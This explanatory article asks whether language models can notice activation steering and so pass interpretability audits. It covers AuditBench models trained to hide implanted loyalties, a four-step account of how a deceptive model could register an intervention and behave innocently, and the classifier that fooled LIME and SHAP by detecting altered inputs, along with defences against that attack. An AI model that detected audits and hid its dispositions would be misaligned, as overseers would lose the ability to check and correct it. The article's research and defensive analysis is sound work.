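# Can a model tell steered activations from natural ones and use that to pass interpretability audits?

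## Activations, steering and audits that change a model's internals

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights learned in training. One use is in safety audits, where researchers might steer a model towards honesty and check whether it reveals a disposition that it hides in ordinary conversation. Such an audit makes sense only if the model can't detect the steering, or at least doesn't act on it. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether this condition holds.

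In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with implanted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess to them. The auditor was another language model with a set of tools. One tool returns two answers to a question: the audited model's normal answer, and the answer it gives while the tool adds a vector associated with honesty to its activations. If the auditor asks about foreign policy and both answers are balanced and harmless, the model may have no hidden loyalty, or the vector may have failed to reveal it. The model may also have detected the vector and behaved well because of it, in which case the second answer gives the auditor no more evidence than the first.

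### Activations and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the *activation* at that layer and token. An activation h with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

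The layers do not simply hand a finished product from one to the next. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it, each layer reads from a running total and adds its own output to that total, which they call the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, the step at layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

where a_ℓ comes from the attention part of the layer, which moves information between tokens, and m_ℓ from a small network that works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this into a plain sum: the activation at any layer equals the token's starting representation plus everything that the layers so far have written. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer actively cancels it.

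This additive design makes steering easy. It also raises the question of whether a model can detect steering, because whatever an outsider adds at layer 40 remains available to every later layer, in the same format as the model's own contributions.

### Steering and the difference of means

To steer, one picks a layer and replaces the activation h there with

h' = h + αv

where v is the *steering vector* and α the *steering strength*. A negative α pushes the other way. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, give an example with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A user proposes to eat only dessert at every meal. With α = 2 the model calls this a great idea, and with α = −2 it declines to recommend the diet. Practice varies as to where the vector goes. Panickssery and colleagues add it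 at every token after the user's prompt, while the tool in *AuditBench* adds it at all tokens, prompt included.

The steering vector usually comes from the model's own activations. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) ran the model on a single pair of contrasting prompts, for instance one about love and one about hate, and subtracted one activation from the other. A single pair is noisy, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds. Each of their pairs is two copies of a multiple-choice question that differ only in the answer letter filled in at the end. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, and one copy ends with the letter for consent while the other ends with the letter for refusal. The steering vector is the mean activation on the copies that show the behaviour minus the mean on the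 copies that do not.

Two invented questions and a model with only two numbers per activation are enough to show the calculation.

| | Answer shows the behaviour | Answer does not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) |
| Question 2 | (5, 2) | (1, 3) | (4, −1) |
| Mean | (4, 1.5) | (1, 2.5) | (3, −1) |

So v = (3, −1). On a new prompt, the model computes h = (2, 2). Steering with α = 1 changes this to (5, 1), with α = 2 to (8, 0), and with α = −1 to (−1, 3).

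In this example, the first number is 8 at α = 2, although it never rose above 5 on the four prompts that produced the vector. The calculation doesn't show whether the model ever reaches 8 without steering. The −1 may be part of the behaviour, or it may equally reflect an accidental difference between the two sets of prompts. If the telling answer always happened to be option A, for example, the vector would include whatever distinguishes the letter A from the letter B. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among such accidental differences. An auditor who adds an "honesty vector" therefore adds honesty plus an unknown remainder, which could also reveal the intervention.

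### Patching, ablation and probes

Steering adds to an activation, while *activation patching* replaces part of one with the corresponding part from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites a chosen piece with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that piece carries information about which landmark is in question. The two prompts share the same language and grammar, so the patch does not change those. *Ablation* is a blunter method that overwrites the piece with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average because zero has no special meaning in the network.

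A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations without changing them. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. With the weights (3, −1) from the example above, the two activations with the behaviour score 8 and 13 and the two without it score 1 and 0, so a threshold of 5.5 separates them. The new prompt's activation, (2, 2), scores 4, so the probe classifies it as lacking the behaviour. After steering with α = 1, it scores 14. The same vector can therefore be used both to measure a property and to change it, and researchers do use the weights of a trained probe as a steering vector.

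Auditors intervene on activations because probes only find correlations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output, and recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then have to confirm. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these methods to non-experts, also distinguishes reading an internal state from intervening on it. A probe reads a run without changing it, so it gives the model nothing to notice. Steering and patching provide evidence about causes, but they do so by changing the run, and the model might notice the change.

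### What an intervention-based audit infers

An *intervention-based audit* changes a model's activations and draws a conclusion from the resulting behaviour. The auditor may try to bring out a disposition, as in the scene above, or to remove something suspected of hiding it. For example, developers have steered models to reduce *evaluation awareness*, the recognition that one is being tested and not deployed, to see how the models act without it. In both cases, if the intervention exposes nothing, the auditor concludes that the disposition is probably absent, because the intervention would probably have exposed it.

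How much an auditor learns from good behaviour under steering depends on how likely steering is to expose a hidden disposition. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has such a disposition, that steering exposes it in 80% of the models that have it, and that models without it always behave well under steering. After a clean result, the chance falls to 0.04 / 0.84, or about 5%. If models with the disposition detect the steering and hide the disposition, so that steering exposes only 10% of them, the chance falls only to 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%. The auditor has then learned very little, even though the transcript looks the same as in the first case.

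The inference depends on two assumptions, one of which is that the changed state is representative of the model's ordinary operation. A model's *natural distribution* is the distribution of activations it produces on ordinary inputs without intervention, and a state is *off-distribution* if it lies where that distribution has little or no mass. Many researchers picture natural activations as lying near an *activation manifold*, a curved region with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) says that such methods fundamentally assume the states they create are realistic for the model, and that this assumption often goes untested. If the assumption is false, the audit can err in either direction. A harmful answer from an off-distribution state may be a product of the intervention,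 and a harmless one may come from a model too disturbed to behave normally. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) makes the issue mathematically precise by asking whether any prompt would have put the model into the steered state.

The other assumption is that the model does not react to the fact that it is being steered. The honesty vector should change the answer by making the model more honest, not by leading it to recognize that it is being audited. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) describes the belief that a model cannot tell that its activations were modified as common but rarely stated. A model can satisfy this assumption while violating the one about representative states, since a model steered strongly enough may produce nonsense without detecting the change. The reverse is harder to imagine, because a model that reacts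 to being steered must have some evidence of it, most obviously something unusual about the steered state.

### Four links from an intervention to a misled auditor

A *deceptive model* here means one that hides a disposition from its auditors and shows it elsewhere. Such a model can pass an audit by noticing the intervention only if the intervention leaves a trace, the model detects that trace and changes its behaviour because of it, and the changed behaviour misleads the auditor.

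Any nonzero steering vector makes h' differ from h, but that difference alone does not leave a *trace*, because the model has only h' and cannot compare the two. A usable trace must therefore lie in h' itself or in a mismatch between h' and its surroundings, as when the activations strongly represent London but the text is about baking bread. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's statistical model of detection, the best possible detector subtracts the activation expected given the prompt, then looks for the vector in what remains. A model that detects steering has to approximate that expected activation from its own computation alone.

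*Registration* means that the trace changes some later computation in a way that separates an intervention from ordinary content. A trace can exist without registration. Suppose that in the two-number example a unit in the next layer applies weights (1, 3) to the stream. It computes 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 before steering and 5 + 3 × 1 = 8 after steering with α = 1. Grant and colleagues discuss directions that leave the output unchanged in this way at length, calling them null-spaces. A vector that changes behaviour must affect some later unit, but that isn't enough for registration, because a unit that responds to flattery in the stream may respond the same way whether the flattery came from the user or the auditor.

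*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) distinguishes a weaker form of detection, noticing that a trial is irregular in some general way, from a stronger one, noticing that someone has changed the activations. Only the stronger form counts as *steering awareness*, a model's ability to infer during its own computation that someone is steering it, and with what. The weaker form may still be enough to mislead an auditor, because a model that becomes cautious whenever anything seems odd would behave well under steering without any concept of steering.

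Experimenters usually measure whether a model registers steering by asking it. They steer the model on some trials but not others, and ask the same question every time. The *detection rate* is the share of steered trials in which the model reports an intervention, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of unsteered trials in which it does. The detection rate isn't enough on its own, because a model that always answers yes scores 100% on both rates without registering anything. Some experiments add an *identification rate*, the share of steered trials in which the model names the concept behind the vector. All three rates count only reports, and a model might register steering without reporting it. For a deceptive model, missing an intervention is worse than a false alarm, because a miss can expose it, while a false alarm only makes it behave well for a while when nobody is auditing it.

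Next, the *behaviour must depend on the registered trace*, so that the model gives harmless answers under steering and shows its hidden disposition otherwise. This is demanding because the vector keeps working after the model has noticed it. If the vector pushes towards confession, the model has to both register the push and withstand it. *Resistance*, which means keeping the original behaviour despite steering, does not show that the model detected the steering, because the vector may be weak or later layers may happen to cancel it.

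Finally, the good behaviour *misleads the auditor* only if it resembles what an innocent model would do under the same vector. A remark about a strange intruding thought would alert the auditor. Fluent answers might too, if the steering is strong enough to make comparable models produce gibberish. All four links have already held together outside language models, when a biased classifier fooled LIME and SHAP, two tools that explain a classifier's decisions by feeding it altered inputs.

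## How a biased classifier fooled LIME and SHAP

A company that wants to use a biased classifier for bail or credit decisions may have to let a regulator query it first. The regulator can't look inside the classifier, but can run an explanation tool such as LIME or SHAP, which feeds in altered versions of real cases and uses the answers to work out which facts about a person matter most. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how the company could pass this check. Their classifiers detected the altered cases and answered them without using race or gender, but decided real cases by race or gender alone.

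### How LIME and SHAP explain one prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains a single decision of any classifier that one can query. Suppose a classifier f has labelled a defendant x as high-risk. LIME makes a large number of altered copies of x, often several thousand, and collects f's answer to each. It then fits a simple linear formula g to those answers, giving more weight to copies that are closer to x. The coefficients of g are the explanation. If race has a large coefficient, then changing race changed the answers a lot. Formally, LIME looks for the g that minimizes

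Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast. The penalty Ω(g) grows with the number of features (input variables such as age or race) in the formula, which keeps the explanation short.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. A regulator would hope to find a classifier's reliance on race in the same way.

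SHAP has the same structure with different choices. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, makes a copy by keeping some of x's features and replacing the others with values from a background dataset. There is no penalty Ω. If x has M features, a copy that keeps k of them gets the weight

(M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k))

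where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them has weight 0.25 and a copy that keeps two has weight 0.125. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the coefficients are Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected prediction when one learns that feature, averaged over all orders in which one could learn the features. The values always add up to the difference between the prediction for x and the average prediction, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

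Both tools produce copies that could not be real people. LIME adds random noise to each numerical feature separately, so a defendant with no prior offences can end up with a negative number of them. SHAP takes its replacement values from the data, but it can combine them in impossible ways because in practice it treats the features as independent. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a dataset of house sizes and prices. To explain a prediction about a large house, SHAP keeps the size and fills in prices from the rest of the data, which yields many large houses at the price of small ones. Slack and colleagues found that even in a two-dimensional plot, LIME's copies were distributed very differently from the real defendants.

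### Building the switch

The construction combines two classifiers. One is the biased classifier f that the company wants to use, and the other is a harmless classifier ψ. The company deploys

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise.

A third classifier, the detector, decides whether an input is real or altered. To train it, Slack and colleagues sampled real cases, made altered copies the way LIME or SHAP would, labelled each case as real or altered, and fitted a random forest, in this case 100 decision trees that vote. The company therefore needs some of its own data and a good guess about the regulator's tool, but it does not need to know when the audit will happen.

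This attack has all four links from the previous section. The altered copies contain a trace, the detector picks it up, e's answer depends on what the detector found, and ψ's answers look innocent. Here, though, the tool alters inputs rather than activations, and people built the switch by hand.

The best-known example uses COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. The dataset covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51.4% of them African-American. Slack and colleagues made f label African-American defendants high-risk and all others low-risk. They also added a column of random zeros and ones, unrelated to race, and made ψ use only that column. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the random column 0 before the attack. After the attack, it gave race 0 and the random column 0.42.

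An example with four invented copies shows why race can vanish so completely. If each copy also has an impossible number of prior offences, the detector sends all four to ψ.

| Copy | Race | Random column | Answer of f | Answer of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIME fits the linear formula g = race to f's answers and g = random column to e's. The second formula correctly describes e on the altered copies, but the company never uses e on cases like those.

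### How often the attack worked

Slack and colleagues ran the attack on two more datasets. In Communities and Crime, which describes 1,994 US communities, f predicted violent crime from the share of white residents. In German Credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants, f used gender. The decoy, the feature that ψ uses, was again a random column for Communities and Crime, but for German Credit it was a real feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. In some runs on the earlier dataset and Communities and Crime, ψ used two random columns and answered 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The table gives results on the tenth of each dataset held out for testing.

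| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack moved first place away from the sensitive feature: LIME, one decoy | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| The same: SHAP, one decoy | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| The same: SHAP, two decoys | 67% | 71% | not run |
| e agrees with f on real cases: LIME version | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| e agrees with f on real cases: SHAP version | 91% | 75% | 80% |

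The deception worked almost perfectly against LIME. With one decoy, the sensitive feature ranked second or third only about as often as any other feature, so a regulator who read further down the list would have found no sign of bias there either. German Credit is perhaps the most worrying case, although its figure is lower, because a lender can easily defend a decision based on loan payments and income. A regulator would be more likely to question a bail decision based on a column of random numbers.

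The attack hid race much less well from SHAP than from LIME. With one decoy, SHAP still ranked race as the most important feature for 16% of the COMPAS test cases, or nearly 100 of about 617 defendants. A regulator who read more than a handful of explanations would probably notice. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja say of their own results that a few explanations that escape the deception would be enough to raise the alarm.

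Two decoys did worse than one because of local accuracy, which spreads the credit over several features when no single one is informative. Suppose that f and ψ both output 1 for a given case, and that race and each decoy take either value half the time, so the average prediction is 0.5. A single decoy then has a Shapley value of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With two decoys, fixing one of them alone does not change the expected output, so they split the 0.5 and get 0.25 each. Now suppose that the detector misclassifies a random 40% of SHAP's queries as real cases. Race gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A single decoy gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and still ranks above race, but two decoys get only 0.15 each, so race ranks first.

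Other groups have closely reproduced the LIME result, but their figures for SHAP vary. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that, on COMPAS with one decoy, LIME never ranked race first, while SHAP did so in 43% of cases, compared with 16% in the original paper. But when Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) reran the attack in *Rule of Thumb*, SHAP mostly did worse. They ran five experiments with each tool, and in nine of the ten the sensitive feature came first in at most 5% of cases. LIME's vulnerability is therefore well established, but how badly SHAP does seems to depend on details of the set-up.

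### What the detector's mistakes cost

If the detector mistakes an altered copy for a real case, f produces the output and some of the bias shows up in the explanation. The opposite error sends a real case to ψ, so the company doesn't get the decision it wanted from f.

Agreement is lower in the last row of the table because the detector misclassified some real cases. A random column agrees with f about half the time by chance, so 91% agreement on COMPAS implies that the detector sent roughly 18% of real defendants to ψ. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja measured this directly in their version of the attack and found a similar rate, with f deciding about 80% of real cases and the rest effectively decided at random. On Communities and Crime, 75% agreement implies that ψ decided about half of all cases, so a company that wanted to discriminate would do so only half the time and make its other decisions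 arbitrarily. These errors don't appear in the explanations, but they could make the classifier useless for its purpose.

Slack and colleagues also trained detectors of varying quality on COMPAS and measured them by F1 score. This score combines the share of flagged cases that are altered with the share of altered cases that the detector flags, and a perfect detector scores 1. LIME kept revealing the classifier's use of race until the detector's score approached 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45 but worsened gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

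The company also has to guess which tool the regulator will use. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. The settings within a tool mattered much less. The attack on LIME still worked when the distance measure or the width of the weighting function changed, and the attack on SHAP still worked with a background of 5 or 15 typical cases, though the detector had trained on 10. A regulator therefore gains some protection by keeping the choice of tool secret, but almost none by only adjusting the settings.

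### Attacks that need no detector

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues later showed, in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), that a model can hide bias without detecting the auditor. They manipulated counterfactual explanations, which tell a rejected applicant what change would have led to acceptance. Common algorithms find these explanations by starting from the applicant's data and moving step by step towards acceptance, while trying to keep the total change small. The researchers trained a neural network so that a slight shift in the starting point makes this search end in a very different place.

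On Communities and Crime, the search required an average change of 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for everyone else. After the researchers added a small fixed vector to everyone else's data, the same search required a change of only 1.8 for them, about a twentieth as much. With three other search algorithms, the vector reduced the required change by factors of 2.3 to 4.5. The networks' accuracy was within 1% of that of ordinary networks. The company could add the vector to the data of applicants it favours, and an auditor who does not know the vector would see equal treatment. More realistic queries would not expose the trick, because the auditor's searches already start from real cases.

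*The Unseen Hand* (2026) describes attacks on SHAP that shuffle a model's ranked outputs or scores without changing its inputs or internal structure. But some practical versions of SHAP could detect the earlier shuffling attacks, and shuffling sometimes left the fairness figures unchanged.

### Altered copies that look real

One obvious repair is to make the altered copies so realistic that no detector can pick them out. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) replaced LIME's random noise with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce artificial records and another learns to tell them from real ones. They also used the second network to throw out unconvincing copies. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried three generators, and the best one built records by walking down randomly chosen decision trees fitted to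 the data.

Both groups tested one attacker who trained the detector on ordinary LIME copies and another who trained it on copies from the same generator the auditor used. The table shows how often the sensitive feature ranked first with one decoy. In both papers, ordinary LIME ranked it first 0% of the time when the detector was trained on ordinary LIME copies.

| | COMPAS | German Credit | Communities and Crime |
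|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues, attacker trained on ordinary copies | 99.9% | 60.8% | 7.0% |
| Saito and colleagues, attacker trained on the generator | 84.3% | 28.8% | 6.2% |
| Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, attacker trained on ordinary copies | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, attacker trained on the generator | 100% | 92% | 0% |

Realistic copies worked very well on COMPAS, which has few features, but mostly failed on Communities and Crime, which has about 100. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the features of the larger dataset constrain one another too tightly. For example, the shares of white, Asian and other residents have to add up to one, and a detector can learn this rule and spot copies that break it. On this dataset, Saito and colleagues' version still ranked the share of white residents among the top ten features in 83% of cases, even against the better-informed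 attacker.

The same repair was much less reliable for SHAP. With the tree-based generator, SHAP ranked race first in 93% of COMPAS cases when the attacker had trained on ordinary copies, but in only 20% when the attacker had trained on that generator's output. SHAP splices generated values into a real case, and the mixture can be unrealistic even when both parts are realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja got better results with IME, an older and slower tool that also computes Shapley values but doesn't fit a linear formula. Without any repair, IME ranked race first in 77% of COMPAS cases and gender first in 67% of German Credit cases, but its rate on Communities and Crime was only 7.5%.

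Realistic copies also make an attacker give up more of the discrimination to keep it hidden. The attacker can lower the risk of exposure by raising the detector's threshold for letting f decide a case. With a detector trained on the tree-based generator for LIME, f decided 54% of real COMPAS cases at the normal threshold of 0.5 but only 14% at 0.7, which removes most of the discrimination.

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists other defences that change the copies in related ways: a neighbourhood version of SHAP that draws replacement values from similar cases, a version of LIME that obeys constraints set by the user, and a way to fill in SHAP's missing features with statistical stand-ins called knockoffs. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) point out in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* that the constrained LIME needs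 an expert to write the constraints and works only on discrete data. They also note that nobody had established whether the neighbourhood version of SHAP explains ordinary models as well as the original does.

### Detecting the switch

Carmichael and Scheirer's own defence leaves the copies as they are and looks for signs that the classifier treats them differently. The auditor first collects the classifier's answers on real cases. For each altered copy, the auditor then finds the most similar real cases and compares their answers with the answer to the copy. The score is

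d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours that got the same answer as the copy and d_other the typical distance to neighbours that got a different one. If the distances are 1 and 3, the score is 0.75 and the answer fits its surroundings. If they are 3 and 1, the score is 0.25 and the answer looks out of place. Under the attack, f has answered the neighbours and ψ has answered the copy, so low scores pile up.

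The auditor compares the scores of altered copies with those of real cases and reports an attack if the gap exceeds a threshold. Across the three datasets, Carmichael and Scheirer caught every attack on SHAP without a false alarm at any threshold between 0 and 0.12. For LIME, the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12, because the honest COMPAS classifier had a gap of 0.11 and the attacked classifiers on Communities and Crime had gaps of 0.12. An auditor who had to fix a threshold in advance would probably have missed some attacks on LIME or accused an honest company.

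LIME's copies cause problems here too, because they lie so far from real data that even an honest classifier produces odd outputs for them, much like those of a switched one. The auditor can also use the scores to repair an explanation, by discarding copies with low scores and drawing new ones until enough remain. The repaired explanations revealed the features that the attack had hidden and were close to those the tools produced without an attack. The method needs a representative sample of real cases, but the sample need not be large. On COMPAS, the scores were hardly worse with a tenth of the data. Carmichael and Scheirer tested the method on the original attacks, but a company that knew of the defence could choose a ψ that disagrees with f less often.

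In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiplied LIME's and SHAP's values for each feature to try to exploit the fact that the two tools fail at different points. On COMPAS, the combination identified race in more than 80% of cases until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which its success rate declined gradually, as SHAP's does. But the detectors in these tests targeted either LIME or SHAP, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not build one for the combination. An obvious next step for an attacker is to train a detector on both kinds of copies. Multiplication gives little protection against such a detector, because a feature that gets zero from LIME also gets zero in the product, whatever its SHAP value.

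### Explaining without altered copies

An auditor who can read the classifier's code or weights does not have to rely on its answers to altered copies of an input. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's structure to compute the smallest sets of features that guarantee a decision whatever values the other features take. It then ranks features by how often they appear in these sets or how small the sets containing them are. In the paper's experiments, these rankings withstood the attack and revealed biases that LIME and SHAP missed. The method requires access that companies often refuse, and exact computation is intractable in general for most common types of model, so it needs specialized solvers.

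Rawal and colleagues instead use only the classifier's answers to real cases, where the attack has to leave the bias in place. The auditor sends no altered copies for the detector to catch. Their method learns a score for each value of each feature, so that the scores of any random selection of features add up to a good estimate of the classifier's answer. The feature with the largest score, positive or negative, is the most important for that case. In each of the ten experiments where LIME and SHAP mostly failed, this method ranked the sensitive feature first in more than 89% of cases, and in six of them it did so in all cases.

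However, the method measures what predicts a decision, which may differ from what causes it. If a lender's classifier used only postcodes, and postcodes were closely linked to race, then race would help predict the decisions and could get a high score, even though changing an applicant's race would not change the decision. Probes have the same weakness. To rule it out, an auditor has to change the suspected cause and check whether the output changes.

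## How patching and averaging push activations off their natural distribution

Activation patching can combine activations from two ordinary runs into a mixture that would not occur naturally, much as SHAP can create an unrealistic input such as a large house with the price of a small one. Grant and colleagues proved that for most shapes the natural distribution could have, some mixtures fall outside it. They also measured this effect in language models and worked out when it should concern researchers.

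### Mixing two natural activations

Suppose an activation has two numbers and natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre (c₁, c₂). The points (c₁ + r, c₂) and (c₁, c₂ + r) are both on the edge of the disc. If a researcher patches the second number of the second point into the first point, the result is (c₁ + r, c₂ + r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, which is about 41% further than the edge of the disc. No patch between natural activations can land further away, because neither number can differ from the centre's by more than r.

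Grant and colleagues show that patching always stays within the shape formed by natural activations only if that shape is a Cartesian product, which means that each coordinate has its own set of allowed values and every combination of them occurs. Each allowed value occurs in some natural activation, so one can start from any natural activation and patch in a chosen value for each coordinate, one at a time. If no patch leaves the shape, the final combination belongs to it too. A regular grid of separate points qualifies. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or holes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes do. The axes are the ones along which the researcher patches, so a box that is safe for one method may be unsafe for another that rotates the space first.

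If the region of natural activations is bounded, steering with any nonzero vector pushes some of them outside it, whatever the region's shape. Otherwise, one could add the vector repeatedly and always stay inside, which is impossible in a bounded region. These arguments show only that some activations end up outside, not how often this happens in a real model or how far outside they land. An activation can also be off-distribution even if some prompt could produce it.

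### Measuring the shift in language models

Grant and colleagues measured three methods:

- *Mean-difference patching* is activation steering with a difference of means, under another name.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a large dictionary and then rebuilds the activation from them.
- *Boundless DAS* learns a rotation of the activation space that gives each variable in a hypothesized algorithm its own coordinates, learns how many coordinates each variable needs, and patches those. DAS stands for distributed alignment search.

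The researchers compared natural and altered activations using the *Earth Mover's Distance* (EMD). When both sets have the same number of points, each natural point is paired with a different altered point, and the EMD is the smallest average distance that any such pairing gives. For example, if the natural points are at 0 and 2 on a line and the altered points are at 1 and 5, pairing 0 with 1 and 2 with 5 gives an average distance of (1 + 3)/2 = 2. The other pairing gives (5 + 1)/2 = 3, so the EMD is 2. Two samples of natural activations also differ from each other, so the researchers subtracted the EMD between two natural samples.

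The mean-difference patching test used Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 100 contexts and four token positions at every layer, and averaged the result over the layers. The autoencoder test compared 2,000 reconstructed activations from layer 25 of the same model with 2,000 natural ones. The Boundless DAS test used 1,000 patched activations from an earlier experiment in which a Llama-based model solved a reasoning task about prices. All three methods moved the activations away from the natural distribution, even where the interventions had the intended effect on behaviour. The distances depend on the size of the activations at each layer, so they are a poor guide to which method is worst.

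The autoencoder result is perhaps the most surprising, because rebuilding an activation isn't meant to change it. An auditor who steers by adjusting one feature in the dictionary and then substitutes the rebuilt activation would add the error from rebuilding to the intended change. These interventions were also fairly mild, whereas Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. They don't conclude that the three methods are invalid, since some departures from the natural distribution don't affect what a researcher wants to know.

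### Changes that later layers ignore

A change is harmless for many purposes if the next step of the computation cancels it, as in the earlier example of a unit that computes 8 both before and after steering. Many networks also apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so changing one negative input to another doesn't affect its output.

Another harmless case involves two quantities that rise and fall together. Suppose natural activations include (1, 1) and (5, 5) but never (5, 1), and the next layer uses only the sign of the second number. Patching the second number from (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives the unnatural combination (5, 1), but the sign is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

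Later layers ignore more of an activation at some points in a model than at others. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, each layer has an MLP, which processes each token separately. It computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then combines them into 768, so changing the hidden numbers along at least 2,304 independent directions has no effect on later computation. But in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) checked the residual stream after layer 8 and found no direction that all later components ignore. Any vector that an auditor adds there can therefore, in principle, be read by some later component.

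In practice, models dampen small changes to their activations. *finding features in transformers contrastive directions* gradually rotated activations at an early layer of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models and measured how much the second-to-last layer changed. Small rotations had little effect, but rotations towards a difference of means, such as the one between English and Mandarin text, started to have a clear effect at much smaller sizes than rotations in random directions. Steering vectors are usually differences of means, so they are among the changes a model is least likely to dampen.

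Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on what the researcher claims. If patching an unnatural activation into a model makes it do X, the researcher has found a pathway that produces X, but not necessarily the one the model uses on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues draw this distinction in slides for a talk on the paper. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves when nobody steers it needs to show that the model uses the pathway on ordinary inputs too.

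### A hidden pathway in a three-unit network

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a unit, direction or circuit that is silent on natural inputs but affects behaviour under an intervention. Their example is small enough to check by hand. The activation has four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and the next layer has three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

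u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the steering vector from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the results before and after adding this vector to the class-B activations.

| | Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
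|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both steered activations switch the network's answer to class A, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would count two successes. In case 1, however, the whole score comes from u₃, a route the network never uses for class A because u₃ is zero for every natural activation. The sum for u₃ is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the last term is positive only because steering made h₄ negative, which never happens naturally.

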